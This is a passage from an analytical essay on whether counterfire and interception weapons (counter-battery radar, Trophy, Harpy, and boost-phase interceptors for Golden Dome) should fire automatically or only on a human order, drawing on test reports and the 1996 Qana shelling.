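The method does not work for drones and cruise missiles. They have engines and wings and can change course, so the defender cannot work out the first fifty kilometers of their flight from the last ten. A drone may have circled a town and approached from the side opposite its launcher. To find the launch site, the defender has to track the drone from takeoff, locate the radio transmitter that controls it, or get the location from a source other than the radar.

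### A circle on the map

With an error of up to 50 meters, the launch site could be anywhere in a circle of about 7,850 square meters, slightly more than a soccer field. In a village, that circle could contain a dozen houses as well as the mortar.

The Army's accuracy requirements for the Q-53 depend on the weapon, the range and the radar's search mode, according to the *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Each requirement gives a distance in meters or a percentage of the range, and the table assumes that the larger figure applies.

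| Weapon and search mode | Requirement | Assumed range | Radius | Area of the circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mortar, 90-degree sector | 30 m or 0.3% | 10 km | 30 m | about 2,800 m² |
| Mortar, all directions | 50 m or 0.5% | 10 km | 50 m | about 7,850 m² |
| Rocket, 90-degree sector | 30 m or 0.3% | 60 km | 180 m | about 102,000 m² |
| Artillery or rocket, all directions | 75 m or 1% | 20 km | 200 m | about 126,000 m² |

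In a second test in June 2015, the radar met these requirements in most conditions, though not for volleys of artillery in its 90-degree modes. But the test office measured the median error, so half of the launchers could be farther from the reported location than the requirement allows. Avery and Shaw also found that the errors were skewed, with a few much larger than the rest. An officer looking at the coordinates of one launch point cannot tell whether it has one of these large errors. The guns' own spread adds to the radar's error.

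### Launch points where nobody fired

The radar can also report a launch when nobody has fired. The Army's limit was one false report per 12 hours. In the 2015 test, the radar averaged 0.5 per 12 hours when it searched in all directions, 0.7 in its normal 90-degree mode and 6.6 in its short-range mode. These rates were far below the 2014 average of 16.6 across all modes. In one 1.8-hour period, however, a radar reported 23 false targets, about one every five minutes, and the testers did not know why. The Army planned further software fixes.

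DOT&E warned that an operator could not distinguish these false targets from real ones, and that units might fire "at non-enemy locations" as a result. Aircraft may cause some of the false targets. Near a Marine Corps air station, the rate in the normal 90-degree mode rose to about six per 12 hours, though the data could not show that aircraft were the cause.

The radar made the opposite mistake with mortar volleys. Shells fired close together could look like one large object, which the software classified as an aircraft, so the radar gave no launch point. The software also labeled many single rockets and artillery shells as mortar shells, which can lead a commander to choose the wrong kind of response.

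The earlier decision rule, with its invented losses, would let a machine fire back only if fewer than about 1% of its triggers were false. Even at a good rate of 0.7 false launches in 12 hours, about 6.5% of the reported launch points would be false if the enemy fired from ten places. The share would fall below 1% only if the enemy fired from about 70 places in that time. Automatic counterfire would therefore be least reliable along a quiet border, where a mistaken strike could do the most political damage. Requiring two radars to detect the same shot would help, and C-RAM already uses this check to reduce false warnings.

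### From the radar to the gun

Under the U.S. Army's *Field Artillery Target Acquisition* (2015), the radar crew sends the launch point to a counterfire section, a small staff that usually works at an artillery battalion's headquarters. The section turns the launch point into target data and passes the data to a weapon according to a preapproved table that matches types of target with types of attack. A fire direction center then calculates how to aim, and the gun crew fires. The data travel through AFATDS, the Army's fire-control computer network.

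| Step | What the equipment does | What a person has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locating the launcher | Calculates the launch point and drafts a request for fire | Stop the request if it looks wrong |
| Selecting the target | Compares the launch point with the approved table | Decide whether to attack it, and with what |
| Clearing the fire | Shows known units, aircraft and restricted areas | Confirm that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way, and check for civilians |
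| Aiming | Calculates direction, elevation and charge | Check the data and lay the gun |
| Firing | Carries the order to the crew | Give the order and fire |

Staff can combine or shorten these steps. A "quickfire channel" sends the radar's launch points straight to a gun battery's computer, bypassing the counterfire section. The U.S. Army requires controls on such a channel so that clearance still happens, but clearance is mainly a check for danger to friendly forces. If nobody but the bypassed staff compared the launch point with other intelligence, the channel removes that comparison, and the battery has to rely on the radar.

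### Zones that request fire

Officers can draw zones on the radar's map in advance to mark which launches matter most. The Q-53 and similar radars accept up to 1,000 zones of four kinds.

- A *critical friendly zone* surrounds something the commander wants to protect. If the computer predicts that a round will land there, it automatically sends a top-priority request to fire on the launch point, unless the radar operator overrides it.
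- A *call-for-fire zone* surrounds a place where the commander expects enemy launchers. A launch from inside it produces a second-priority request, which the commander can raise to the first.
- An *artillery target intelligence zone* surrounds an area that the commander only wants to watch. A launch there produces a report.
- A *censor zone* makes the radar ignore every launch from inside it, usually to keep friendly guns from showing up as enemy ones.

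*Target Acquisition and IEW Systems*, from an earlier Army manual, describes the same automatic request and manual override for the radars that the Q-53 replaced.

These zones do not authorize a strike by themselves. In *Deliver Fires*, part of another field artillery manual, a call for fire is the request that starts a mission, and the analysis of how to attack follows. Staff who receive a top-priority request can still refuse it.

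But with the zones, the request goes out unless the radar operator stops it, even if the operator is busy or unsure. If there is also a quickfire channel, a table that assigns, for example, 12 shells to every top-priority request, and an area that staff have cleared for the next hour, the only decision left is the battery's order to fire. A crew trained to fire quickly may give that order almost automatically. In that case, the commander has in effect authorized the strike in advance, even if not in writing.

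The two zones that trigger fire requests differ in how much the commander knows about the target. Officers have to study the place where they expect launchers before drawing a call-for-fire zone, so they have a chance to notice a school there. A critical friendly zone surrounds the place under attack and can trigger a request against any launch point the radar finds, including one that nobody has looked at. The critical friendly zone gets the higher priority, which makes sense for protecting troops but is a poor basis for authorizing fire in advance.

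### How many seconds a person has

Suppose a mortar crew leaves its position 120 seconds after firing. Detection takes 20 seconds, data transfer 10, laying the gun 30 and the shell's flight 30. These add up to 90 seconds, which leaves a person 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. The table covers other departure times.

| Crew leaves after | No human decision (90 s) | 30-second decision (120 s) | 2-minute decision (210 s) |
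| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 s | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 100 s | In time | Too late | Too late |
| 150 s | In time | In time | Too late |
| 5 minutes | In time | In time | In time |

Removing the person from the decision to fire changes the outcome only against crews in the middle of this range. Very fast crews escape either way, and slow crews stay long enough for a person to order the strike.

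Published estimates are less favorable to the defender. In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, considers a target 50 kilometers from a rocket launcher. The rocket takes about a minute to arrive, and validating the detection, clearing the airspace, approving the mission and sending it to the launcher take another one to two minutes at best. The reply therefore lands two to three minutes after detection. With her one-minute flight time in the budget above, even an automatic reply would take the full 120 seconds and only just catch the crew at that distance.

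Officers from the 1st Cavalry Division's artillery, writing in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2021), similarly concluded from exercises that counterfire in reply to enemy shots was "mostly ineffective" at division level. They attributed this to the distances, the flight times and the time needed for clearance, even when clearance was fully digital and automated.

Locating the launch site may also take longer because the radar is off when the first shells arrive. Transmitting reveals the radar's position, so the Army advises crews facing an enemy with detection equipment to transmit for no more than two minutes at a time. If the radar is off, someone has to notice the attack and have the radar switched on, and it can track only later shells.

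The division's officers responded by looking for enemy launchers before the launchers fired. They put analysts of intercepted signals and aerial images next to the counterfire staff, with teams assigned to hunt for enemy artillery. They reported that this largely overcame the problem of time and distance, though their evidence came from their own unit's training. Searching early also lets people make much of their judgment while they still have time. An analyst who has watched a battery for an hour knows more about it than a radar can show after one shot.

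### Maven, TITAN and ASTARTE

Three US programs aim to shorten the steps between the radar and the gun. Ezekannagha describes how each could be used in counterfire.

The Maven Smart System combines data from satellites and other sensors, scores possible targets and puts them in a queue with much of the paperwork already filled in. It can present them to an operator for validation or pass them to fire-control systems as nominations. In recent Army exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven worked as efficiently as one from the Iraq War with more than 2,000 staff. Maven is most useful for finding launchers before they fire.

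TITAN, a ground station built by Palantir, combines intelligence from space, aircraft and the ground. It is used closer to the moment of firing. It can take a launch point from a Q-53 radar, add other evidence and a confidence estimate, and give the counterfire staff a recommendation.

ASTARTE, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, maintains a live picture of the airspace and helps staff find a path for shells that avoids friendly aircraft. Clearing airspace is often slow because the information is in several systems or because people update it by hand. Speeding this up does not affect the judgment about what is at the launch site, so ASTARTE carries the least risk of weakening it.

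All three save time in processing and approval, not in the rocket's flight. Commanders can use that time to fire sooner or to give the same officer more time and better evidence. TITAN could give a radar operator information from a different source, which is what the operator most lacks. It could also present a doubtful launch point as a confident recommendation that nobody questions.

Ezekannagha raises several legal problems with firing on a launch point based on its location alone. The location shows where the weapon was at one moment, and the weapon may have moved since. The site may also lie in a restricted area, and its location does not show what surrounds it. She argues that these limits directly affect whether an immediate strike is lawful. The second part of her study covers the law of war in detail.

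Better software may also raise the standard that commanders have to meet. According to the Lieber Institute study, live airspace data reduce the uncertainty that has historically justified taking greater risks. The same reasoning could apply to TITAN. An officer who shells a school by mistake can say that only the radar's coordinates were available, but that defense is much weaker if the system contained a report about the school that the officer did not open.

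### A decision or a click

Like C-RAM, the Army's centralized form of counterfire sends launch points to people rather than directly to a gun. A staff selects targets and has to clear the ground and air before a mission, so the gun is semi-autonomous under US policy.

An officer may give the order without really deciding. For example, an operator who approved launch points from the Q-53's radar display alone would be a worthless check. The Q-53 test showed that false targets look the same as real ones on the display, so the operator could only approve all of them or reject some at random.

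Armies could test whether officers scrutinize launch points before approving fire. During exercises, instructors could insert false launch points, some in empty fields and some beside hospitals, and count how many the officers refuse. If officers approve nearly all of them, their approval is a formality. A high refusal rate for real targets would show that officers are too reluctant to approve strikes.

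If the officer does not answer the request, the gun should not fire, which is the reverse of the override in a critical friendly zone. The officer also needs to see evidence from a source other than the radar, the likely size of the error, and any protected buildings inside or near the circle. Any approval should also expire. The researcher Burak Oktenli, in a Modern War Institute essay about autonomous weapons under jamming, proposes that a weapon's permission lapse if the evidence that justified it changes. Applied to counterfire, this rule would cancel an approval when the radar revises the launch point or a drone shows the truck driving away.

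An officer can read such a display in thirty seconds but cannot investigate a village in that time, so staff have to mark hospitals, shelters and UN posts accurately beforehand. If the map is wrong, even a careful officer can approve a strike that should have been refused.

### Qana, April 1996

On April 18, 1996, during an Israeli offensive against Hezbollah in southern Lebanon, Israeli artillery answered mortar fire from the village of Qana. Shells hit a United Nations compound where more than 800 civilians had taken shelter and killed about a hundred people. Officers had checked the target and given the order to fire. UN Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali sent the Security Council a report by his military adviser, Major General Franklin van Kappen, that includes the Israeli account (*Letter dated 7 May 1996 from the Secretary-General*, 1996).

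According to the Israeli officers, mortar shells had landed as close as 40 meters to an Israeli patrol, which asked for help. Radar located one launch site in Qana at 1:52 p.m. and another at 1:58. The coordinates went automatically to Israel's Northern Command and to an artillery battalion. The battalion checked a map, found that one site was 200 to 300 meters from the UN position, and asked Northern Command what to do. Northern Command checked again and gave permission to fire. Four guns fired 38 shells at the first site between 2:07 and 2:12, and the officers said that a few had overshot.

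Van Kappen's team confirmed that Hezbollah fighters had fired a mortar 220 meters southwest of the compound's center, close to where the Israeli radar had placed it. The impacts formed two groups about 140 meters apart, one near the mortar and one centered on the compound, which did not look like the result of a few stray shells. Thirteen shells detonated in or directly above the compound. Almost all the shells fused to burst in the air went off over the compound, although the Israeli officers said the crews had mixed the fuses at random. Witnesses described the fire shifting from the mortar site to the compound. A video showed an Israeli drone and a helicopter in the area during the shelling, which Israeli officers had repeatedly denied.

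Van Kappen concluded that gross technical or procedural errors were unlikely to explain the shelling, though he could not rule them out completely. The Independent's *We did not kill deliberately, Israel says* described the UN report as claiming a "calculated and deliberate" attack, which is stronger than van Kappen's wording.

Israel rejected the finding. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Report Disputes Israel on Shelling* reports that Foreign Minister Ehud Barak called it "absurd". On May 6, Brigadier General Dan Harel, the director of Israeli artillery, told the UN in a corrected account that a pin on Northern Command's map had marked the compound about 100 meters north of its real position, and that the officers had not allowed for the compound's size. They therefore estimated that the target was 350 meters from the compound, when it was 180 meters from the compound's edge. Harel could not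 explain the two groups of impacts. Van Kappen replied that the new information helped explain why the Israelis had fired at a target so close to the compound, but did not explain his findings about where the shells fell.

According to the Israeli account, the human check failed because of bad data. The battalion noticed the danger and rightly asked for a second opinion, but that opinion relied on a misplaced pin. Software that blocked fire near protected sites would have failed in the same way if someone had entered the same wrong position. An automatic battery with no such block could have fired at the same mortar about 15 minutes earlier, without anyone considering the compound. When Fijian peacekeepers heard the mortar, they expected Israel to retaliate and began moving civilians into shelters. Immediate return fire would have left them no time to do so.

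If soldiers deliberately moved their fire onto the compound, the case counts against relying on human orders. A machine restricted to the mortar's coordinates would not have aimed at a second target, although its shells could still have hit the compound by accident.

The officers had 15 minutes between the first radar fix and the first shell, so lack of time was not the main problem under either account. Neither account in Boutros-Ghali's letter mentions anyone calling the UN to ask about the compound. Harel said that Israel sent a drone to Qana only at 2:18, after the shelling, and that it arrived at 2:31. A drone sent at 1:52, the time of the first radar fix, would have arrived two minutes before the guns fired if it had taken the same 13 minutes. Several witnesses said that a drone was already there.

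## Weapons that blur defense and counterstrike

The Israeli shelling of Qana was a counterstrike, while firing a Phalanx at a mortar shell is an interception. Some weapons can do both, and others intercept a munition so close to its source that the distinction is much less useful. Four questions help classify these weapons.

- Does the weapon hit the munition or its source?
- Are there people aboard the target or beside it?
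- Over whose territory does the weapon hit it?
- What follows if the identification is wrong?

All four answers favor automatic fire against a mortar shell about to land on a base, but a human order for firing back at the mortar that launched it. For the weapons below, some answers favor automatic fire and others favor a human order.

### Trophy and the soldier who fired

Trophy is an active protection system, a radar and launcher that a tank carries to destroy rockets and missiles before they hit it. The Israeli company Rafael makes it. According to a data sheet from Rafael's American partner, Leonardo DRS (2023), the radar detects and classifies the threat, and the system tracks it, calculates where to intercept it and alerts the crew. Trophy launches a countermeasure if the threat would endanger the vehicle, but ignores rockets that will miss.

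A rocket-propelled grenade that averages 200 meters per second covers 100 meters in half a second, which is too fast for a crew to approve each interception. The crew makes its decisions earlier, when it switches Trophy on and sets the zones to protect. If something goes wrong, a commander can switch Trophy off before the next rocket but cannot stop the engagement already under way.

The people most at risk from the interception are soldiers walking beside the tank. According to the data sheet, the countermeasure is non-explosive to limit this danger. *DRS and Rafael Propose New Tank Active Protection System to Army* (2014) quotes a claim that Trophy had defeated dozens of real attacks without injuring anyone nearby or firing at a false target. The claim was part of a sales pitch, so it is weak evidence of the error rate.

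Trophy also uses the track to calculate where the rocket came from. In an interview with Breaking Defense (2018), a Rafael executive objected to the name "active protection system" because an enemy will keep shooting at a tank that only protects itself. He said Trophy would give the shooter's exact location to the tank under fire and to other vehicles.

The 2014 article describes a further step called *slew-to-cue*. While Trophy intercepts the rocket, the tank's main gun, a sensor or a smaller weapon turns toward where the shot came from, so that the crew can "engage, identify or call in fire". A loaded gun may already be pointing at a person by the time a soldier looks at the screen.

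A search of official and technical sources found nothing to confirm or rule out that any fielded version of Trophy fires back without an order. Its makers say it reports the shooter's location and can help aim a weapon. Connecting that signal to the trigger would be a small engineering change, but under US policy it would create an autonomous weapon that selects a person as its target, which requires senior review.

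The case for fast return fire is stronger here than for a mortar several kilometers away, because a soldier with a grenade launcher may reload and fire again within seconds and Trophy carries a limited number of countermeasures. But small errors also matter more in a street. A one-degree error in the calculated direction points the gun 1.7 meters to the side of a shooter 100 meters away, which could be enough to hit the next window. The shooter may also have left a room where the family who lives there is still inside.

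A crew that fires at whatever appears in its sights adds very little judgment. One remedy is to turn a camera toward the shooter and leave the gun where it is until a soldier has looked. This takes a second or two longer, and Trophy can intercept another rocket in the meantime.

### Harpy, HARM and enemy radars

An anti-radiation weapon homes in on the radio energy that a radar transmits. Air forces use these weapons to suppress air defenses, because a radar crew under attack has to switch off or risk being hit. Fighter jets carry the American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM). The Israeli Harpy is a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until a radar transmits, and then dives at the radar.

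The Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radars since the early 1990s, and Tan considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Its operators set the search area and the kinds of signal to look for, and the drone then selects which radar to attack. This is much like ordering troops to shell anything that fires from a patch of woods.

The classification of HARM depends on how the pilot uses it. A pilot who fires at a radar that the jet's warning receiver has just detected has selected the target. A pilot can also fire toward a place where intelligence officers expect a radar and leave the missile to find a matching signal on the way. The 2023 directive counts munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if procedures make it likely that they will find only the targets an operator selected. A missile in the air for a minute or two can plausibly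 meet that condition. It is harder to argue that a drone meets it when the drone searches a large area for hours, during which radars may move or two governments may agree on a ceasefire.

A strike on a radar comes closest to interception when the radar is guiding a missile toward an aircraft. Some surface-to-air missiles depend on a ground radar until they hit, so knocking out the radar makes them miss. But the strike rarely arrives in time. If a battery 30 kilometers away launches a missile that averages 1,000 meters per second, the missile reaches the aircraft in 30 seconds. A HARM anti-radar missile that averages 600 meters per second needs 50 seconds to reach the radar, even if the pilot fires it immediately. The HARM saves the pilot only if the radar crew sees it coming and switches off the radar. Otherwise it protects the next aircraft, which makes it a counterstrike.

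The case is less clear when a radar has locked onto an aircraft but its crew has not fired, since the crew may be preparing to shoot or only watching. Using Harpy to clear a path for bombers, against radars that have not yet tracked anyone, is an attack. It does protect the bombers, but so would almost anything else that weakens the enemy. If the bombers are over the radar's own country, the radar crew is the side that is defending.

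Pilots and opposing radar crews both have reasons to shoot early, because pilots fear fast radar-guided missiles and radar crews fear fast missiles that home in on their signals. Both fears led to mistakes in the 2003 F-16 and Tornado incidents. If both sides automated their responses, one false detection could set off an exchange of fire like the one between the two howitzers in the false-flag example.

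A matching signal reveals little about what is near the transmitter. Air defense crews work in or near their radar vehicles, and a radar may stand beside homes. Armies also build decoy transmitters that imitate radars to draw these weapons away. An armed group could use such a decoy to lure a circling drone onto a neighbor's territory, without firing a rocket or leaving a launcher behind.

### Three minutes to hit a rising missile

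A long-range ballistic missile is a munition as soon as it launches, but it is still close to its launcher for the first few minutes. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) divides the missile's flight into a boost phase of about three minutes, while the motors burn; a midcourse phase of 20 to 30 minutes in space; and a terminal phase of about 30 seconds, as the warhead comes down. Current US defenses against such missiles try to intercept them in midcourse, when light decoys can travel alongside the warhead and look much like it.

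Hitting a missile during its boost phase avoids the decoys, because the missile has not released them yet. Its exhaust is also very bright and easy to track. President Trump's executive order of January 27, 2025 started the missile defense program now called Golden Dome. According to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), the order called for large numbers of orbiting interceptors "capable of boost-phase intercept".

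The physicist David Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, worked out the timetable for a solid-fuel missile that burns for three minutes.

| Time after launch | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 30 s | Satellites can reliably detect the missile |
| 45 s | The defense has tracked it long enough to aim, and can fire if nobody takes time to decide |
| 75 s | The defense can fire if a person takes 30 seconds to decide |
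| 175 s | Last useful moment to hit the missile |
| 180 s | The motors burn out |

An interceptor therefore has 130 seconds to reach the missile without a human decision and 100 seconds with one. If it accelerates at a rate *a* up to a speed *v*, then in *T* seconds it covers a distance of

*vT* − *v*² / 2*a*

Wright assumes an acceleration of 15 g, or 0.147 kilometers per second every second. An interceptor with a top speed of 4.4 kilometers per second covers about 506 kilometers in 130 seconds, but only 374 in 100 seconds. Some of that distance is used to descend from its orbit to the missile's altitude. When the descent is included, 30 seconds of decision time cuts the area the interceptor can protect roughly in half.

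Designers can make up the loss with faster interceptors, but the fuel they need rises steeply with speed. In one of Wright's constellations, with 2,000 satellites spread evenly along their orbits, interceptors must reach 6.6 kilometers per second to cover the same area after a 30-second decision. This raises the mass of each satellite from 855 to 2,490 kilograms, and that of the whole constellation from about 1,700 tons to about 5,000. If the satellites orbit in widely spaced groups of five, each one weighs nearly 20 tons even with no decision time. With 30 seconds to decide, no amount of fuel is enough at that acceleration.

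The cost of an orbital defense therefore creates pressure toward automatic release. In artillery, an army that wants to give an officer more time can accept that some mortar crews will escape. An orbital defense that gives an officer 30 seconds to decide needs thousands of tons of additional satellites, which must be paid for in advance. *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, 2004), which summarizes a study for the American Physical Society, assumes zero decision time in its minimum constellation of about 1,600 satellites.

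Those 30 seconds also improve the evidence. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, the missile moves less than 10 kilometers, so it is hard to tell from its path where it is going. By 75 seconds it has covered about 70 kilometers. Its first stage has burned out, which shows whether it uses solid or liquid fuel and helps predict the rest of its path.

Wright thinks that firing at the first chance would be a poor strategy even if a machine could do it. The defense might waste a scarce interceptor on a rocket that threatens nobody, and an interceptor that starts with a bad estimate needs more fuel to correct its course. Priedhorsky and Wells (2026) disagree in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*. In their simulations, interceptors with adjustable motors can usefully launch before the defense knows the target's precise trajectory, and update their aim on the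 way. But this strategy requires the defense to have already identified the threat, and the paper leaves the difficulty of reliable early detection for later work.

Early launch could also give a person time to intervene. The machine might fire at once, and an officer might then have a minute or more to call off the interceptor before it hits. A false alarm would still waste an interceptor and leave a gap in the coverage, and it might frighten a country that saw a weapon heading for its rocket. But the officer would have a real chance to stop the interception, unlike with Trophy, which allows only half a second.

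### Space launches and falling warheads

Like missiles, rockets that carry satellites rise on a bright plume, so the first threatening signal could come from a missile or from a peaceful space launch, as Kleppner and colleagues point out. Software can exclude most bright spots from jet aircraft and large fires because they don't have a missile's high horizontal speed, but a space rocket does. Its heading and acceleration may eventually show that it is going into orbit, but the defense may have to fire before then. SpaceDaily reports that the same study found the defense would have only seconds to decide, even in the most optimistic scenarios.

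Most of the large rockets such a system would detect are harmless. Countries and companies launch well over a hundred rockets into orbit every year, and no country has ever fired an intercontinental missile at another in war. If wrongly shooting down a space launch did as much harm as letting a real warhead through, the earlier decision rule would allow automatic firing only when the chance of a false alarm was below 50%. Outside a crisis, the chance that a single rising rocket is a satellite launch or a test is close to 100%.

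Many launches are announced in advance, so software could check each rocket against a list of them. The list would not cover secret or rescheduled launches, and an attacker could hide a missile by firing it from near an announced launch. Some space rockets also carry astronauts, and a system that shot one down would kill its crew in public view.

Operators could wait for an intelligence warning before switching a defense to automatic release, much as a Patriot crew can switch during a raid. This would lower the false alarm rate, because a dozen rockets rising from missile fields during a war are probably not satellite launches. It would not help against a surprise attack.

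The interception has to take place near the launch site because the missile cannot travel far in three minutes. According to Kleppner and colleagues, interceptors would typically meet it 400 to 500 kilometers downrange. By the end of its burn, the missile is about 200 kilometers up, in outer space. Outer space belongs to no country, but the missile may be above the attacker or one of its neighbors. An interception inside the atmosphere may take place in the attacker's airspace.

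Parts of an intercepted missile can also land on people. Destroying the booster usually leaves the warhead intact, so the warhead continues on a shorter path and may still explode. Kleppner and colleagues give the example of a North Korean missile aimed at Alaska. The defense would have to hit it within 227 seconds of launch, but the warheads might then strike Russia. A slightly earlier or later hit would change where they land.

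Even a correct interception could drop a nuclear warhead on a country that had no part in the attack. An officer with 30 seconds could not weigh that risk properly, and an automatic system would have to follow a rule someone had written beforehand. Government leaders would need to decide in peacetime which risks to other countries they would accept, and perhaps tell those countries.

The Pentagon's exemption for supervised interception probably does not cover orbital interceptors that select their own targets, because a constellation that protects a continent is hard to describe as local defense. If an operator selected each target missile, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and exempt, but making those selections would use some of the 130 seconds.

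### Golden Dome's schedule and its critics

General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs Golden Dome, described its two stages on September 17, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing defenses to protect against a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on US leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could largely consist of the current ground-based interceptors in Alaska, with some additions.

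Space-based interceptors are still in early testing. In April 2026 the Space Force announced contracts worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies, which must pass four sets of tests, called gates. They first test designs and components, then build something that can go into space, prove that it works there, and prove that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. Guetlein said in August that he had not seen the results of the first gate but had heard that all the companies would continue, according to Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026).

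On November 30, CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* said officials had dropped SpaceX and two others from the software work because of poor performance at the first gate. They also dropped Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly from work on firing interceptors from spacecraft. In March 2025, Booz Allen had proposed a constellation of satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each. Wright calculated that the part that homes in on the missile alone would weigh about 95 kilograms with fuel.

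Flight tests should begin in 2027 and continue into 2028. The Space Force promises an "initial capability" in 2028, but its competition plan schedules the first interceptions for June 2029. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* says the military could start buying successful systems in 2030, though Guetlein may never order them. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him telling Congress in April that if boost-phase interception from space is "not affordable and scalable, we will not produce it".

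The reported tests cover whether the interceptors work and what they cost, but not who or what would release them. Defense Secretary Hegseth has praised autonomy in another part of the program. In June 2026, NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026) quoted him saying that a system had "autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" threats in a test. The targets were drones and cruise missiles, and his statement does not make clear whether a person approved the shots.

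Supporters want to stop missiles before they can release decoys or several warheads. In TWZ's *Space-Based Missile Interceptors for Golden Dome Being Tested by Northrop*, General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, says he wants interceptions as far from the United States as possible. According to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, the Missile Defense Agency responded to the physicists' 2003 study by defending boost-phase weapons as one layer among several, which would not have to stop everything. The study group agreed that these weapons could contribute to a layered defense if the later layers could handle the debris.

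The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* says that missile defense gives leaders "the time and options they need" in a crisis. This extends Schelling's argument about forces that can survive an attack to a president deciding whether to retaliate. But boost-phase weapons give the president more time for that decision only if the decision to intercept is made almost immediately. If the rocket was carrying a satellite, intercepting it may start a crisis.

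Critics doubt that the interceptors would work against a determined enemy. At any moment, most satellites in a constellation are too far from a given launch site to intercept a missile. *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk given to the American Physical Society in April 2026, estimates that it would take 4,000 interceptors to defend against one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 to defend against ten launched together. Those figures allow 30 seconds to assess the launch, and allowing more time would raise them substantially. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* reports a lower estimate from the Congressional Budget Office of about 7,800 satellites against ten missiles. The budget office estimates that Golden Dome as Trump described it would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein expects to spend $185 billion over ten.

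An enemy could also shorten its missiles' burn time. Wright cites Defense Department studies showing that long-range missiles can burn out in less than a minute. If the burn lasts 60 seconds, an interceptor that fires automatically at 45 seconds has 10 seconds left to make a useful intercept. At 15 g it travels about 7 kilometers in that time, so removing the human decision would no longer help. In *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (Defense One, 2026), two MIT physicists expect Russia, China and North Korea to shorten their burn times if the United States builds the system.

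Stein and colleagues conclude that the interceptors would be expensive, easy to get around and likely to provoke destabilizing responses. One such response would be to attack the satellites first. Wright notes that fairly cheap missiles could destroy the few about to pass over a launch site, leaving a gap in the defense. In a crisis, that would give an attacker a reason to strike early and the defender a reason to treat the loss of a satellite as the start of a nuclear attack.

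The critics' technical case is strong for large or modern arsenals, because software cannot change orbital motion or missile burn times. It is weaker for a few older liquid-fuel missiles, which burn for four or five minutes. By Wright's figures, even in the widely spaced constellation, an interceptor satellite for a five-minute burn would weigh 780 kilograms with no decision time and 1,030 kilograms with 30 seconds. That increase is small enough to make keeping a person in the decision practical. North Korea already has a solid-fuel missile, though, so this exception may not last.

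### Bombers, drone carriers and pilots

Interception can go on indefinitely without ending the attacks. Suppose ten bombers each release eight cruise missiles from far inside their own country, and the defense stops 90% of them, so eight get through. After ten such raids the defender has taken 80 hits and used at least 720 interceptors, and the attacker still has ten bombers. Destroying the bombers would do more than any improvement in the interceptors.

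Ukraine attacked the source of this problem in June 2025 with Operation Spiderweb, when small drones struck airfields deep inside Russia. According to Tan, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, while software on each drone could correct its course and identify targets if the radio link failed. A machine did not need to choose the targets, because Ukraine had planned the operation long in advance and parked bombers do not have to be hit within seconds of a radar detection.

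A bomber in flight is harder to classify. If it is heading for the defended place and has not released its missiles, shooting it down prevents the attack and may be the last chance to stop all eight missiles at once. If it has released them and turned for home, shooting it down is a counterstrike. Either way, it has a crew aboard, and the friendly-fire cases of 2003 and 2024 show how easily a defender can misidentify an aircraft. A person should decide whether to fire, and usually has time to, because a bomber is visible to radar for much longer than a shell.

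Drone carriers range from large aircraft to ordinary trucks. A large uncrewed aircraft carrying small attack drones toward a base is a source of attacks, but it has nobody on board. Over the defender's own land, it can be as suitable for automatic interception as the drones it carries, as long as the sensors can distinguish it from a crewed aircraft. The same limit would make sense for the US exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles.

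For Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine hid drones in trucks and launched them close to the airfields they attacked. A defender that found such a truck a minute before launch would have an urgent reason to destroy it. But the truck would look like any other, and the driver might not know what it carried. A machine that fired at suspicious trucks would kill many innocent drivers for each drone carrier it stopped.

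Small drones often have a pilot a few kilometers away who sends commands by radio. Two receivers can each measure the direction of the signal, and the pilot's transmitter should be where lines drawn in those directions cross. An error of two degrees shifts a line by 175 meters at five kilometers, so the search area may be several times wider than the 50-meter circle from a good counterfire radar. More receivers, or a drone sent to look, can narrow the search area.

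Even a perfect fix locates only an antenna, and the pilot may be in a shelter some distance away, connected to it by a cable, or may be sending commands through a relay drone. A drone that trails an optical fiber has no radio link to trace, and one that navigates by itself may have no pilot. The person beside the transmitter could also be a journalist or hobbyist flying a different drone. US civil aviation rules require many drones to broadcast the position of their control station, so their pilots are easy to find even if they are doing nothing wrong.

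Shooting down a cheap drone leaves its pilot free to launch another, so finding the pilot may be the only defense that lasts beyond the next flight, although an army can train more pilots. A base that can shoot down or jam most incoming drones can afford to wait for a human to order a strike on the pilot. Jamming the control link stops many drones without killing anyone on the ground. An automatic weapon aimed at the pilot would select a person from a radio signal, which is a much worse basis for a lethal decision than an incoming shell's track is for an interception.

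### The answers compared

A single concern can be enough to justify requiring a human order. Boost-phase interception targets a munition and usually endangers nobody aboard, but where it happens and the consequences of a mistake make automatic release about as dangerous as an automatic counterstrike.

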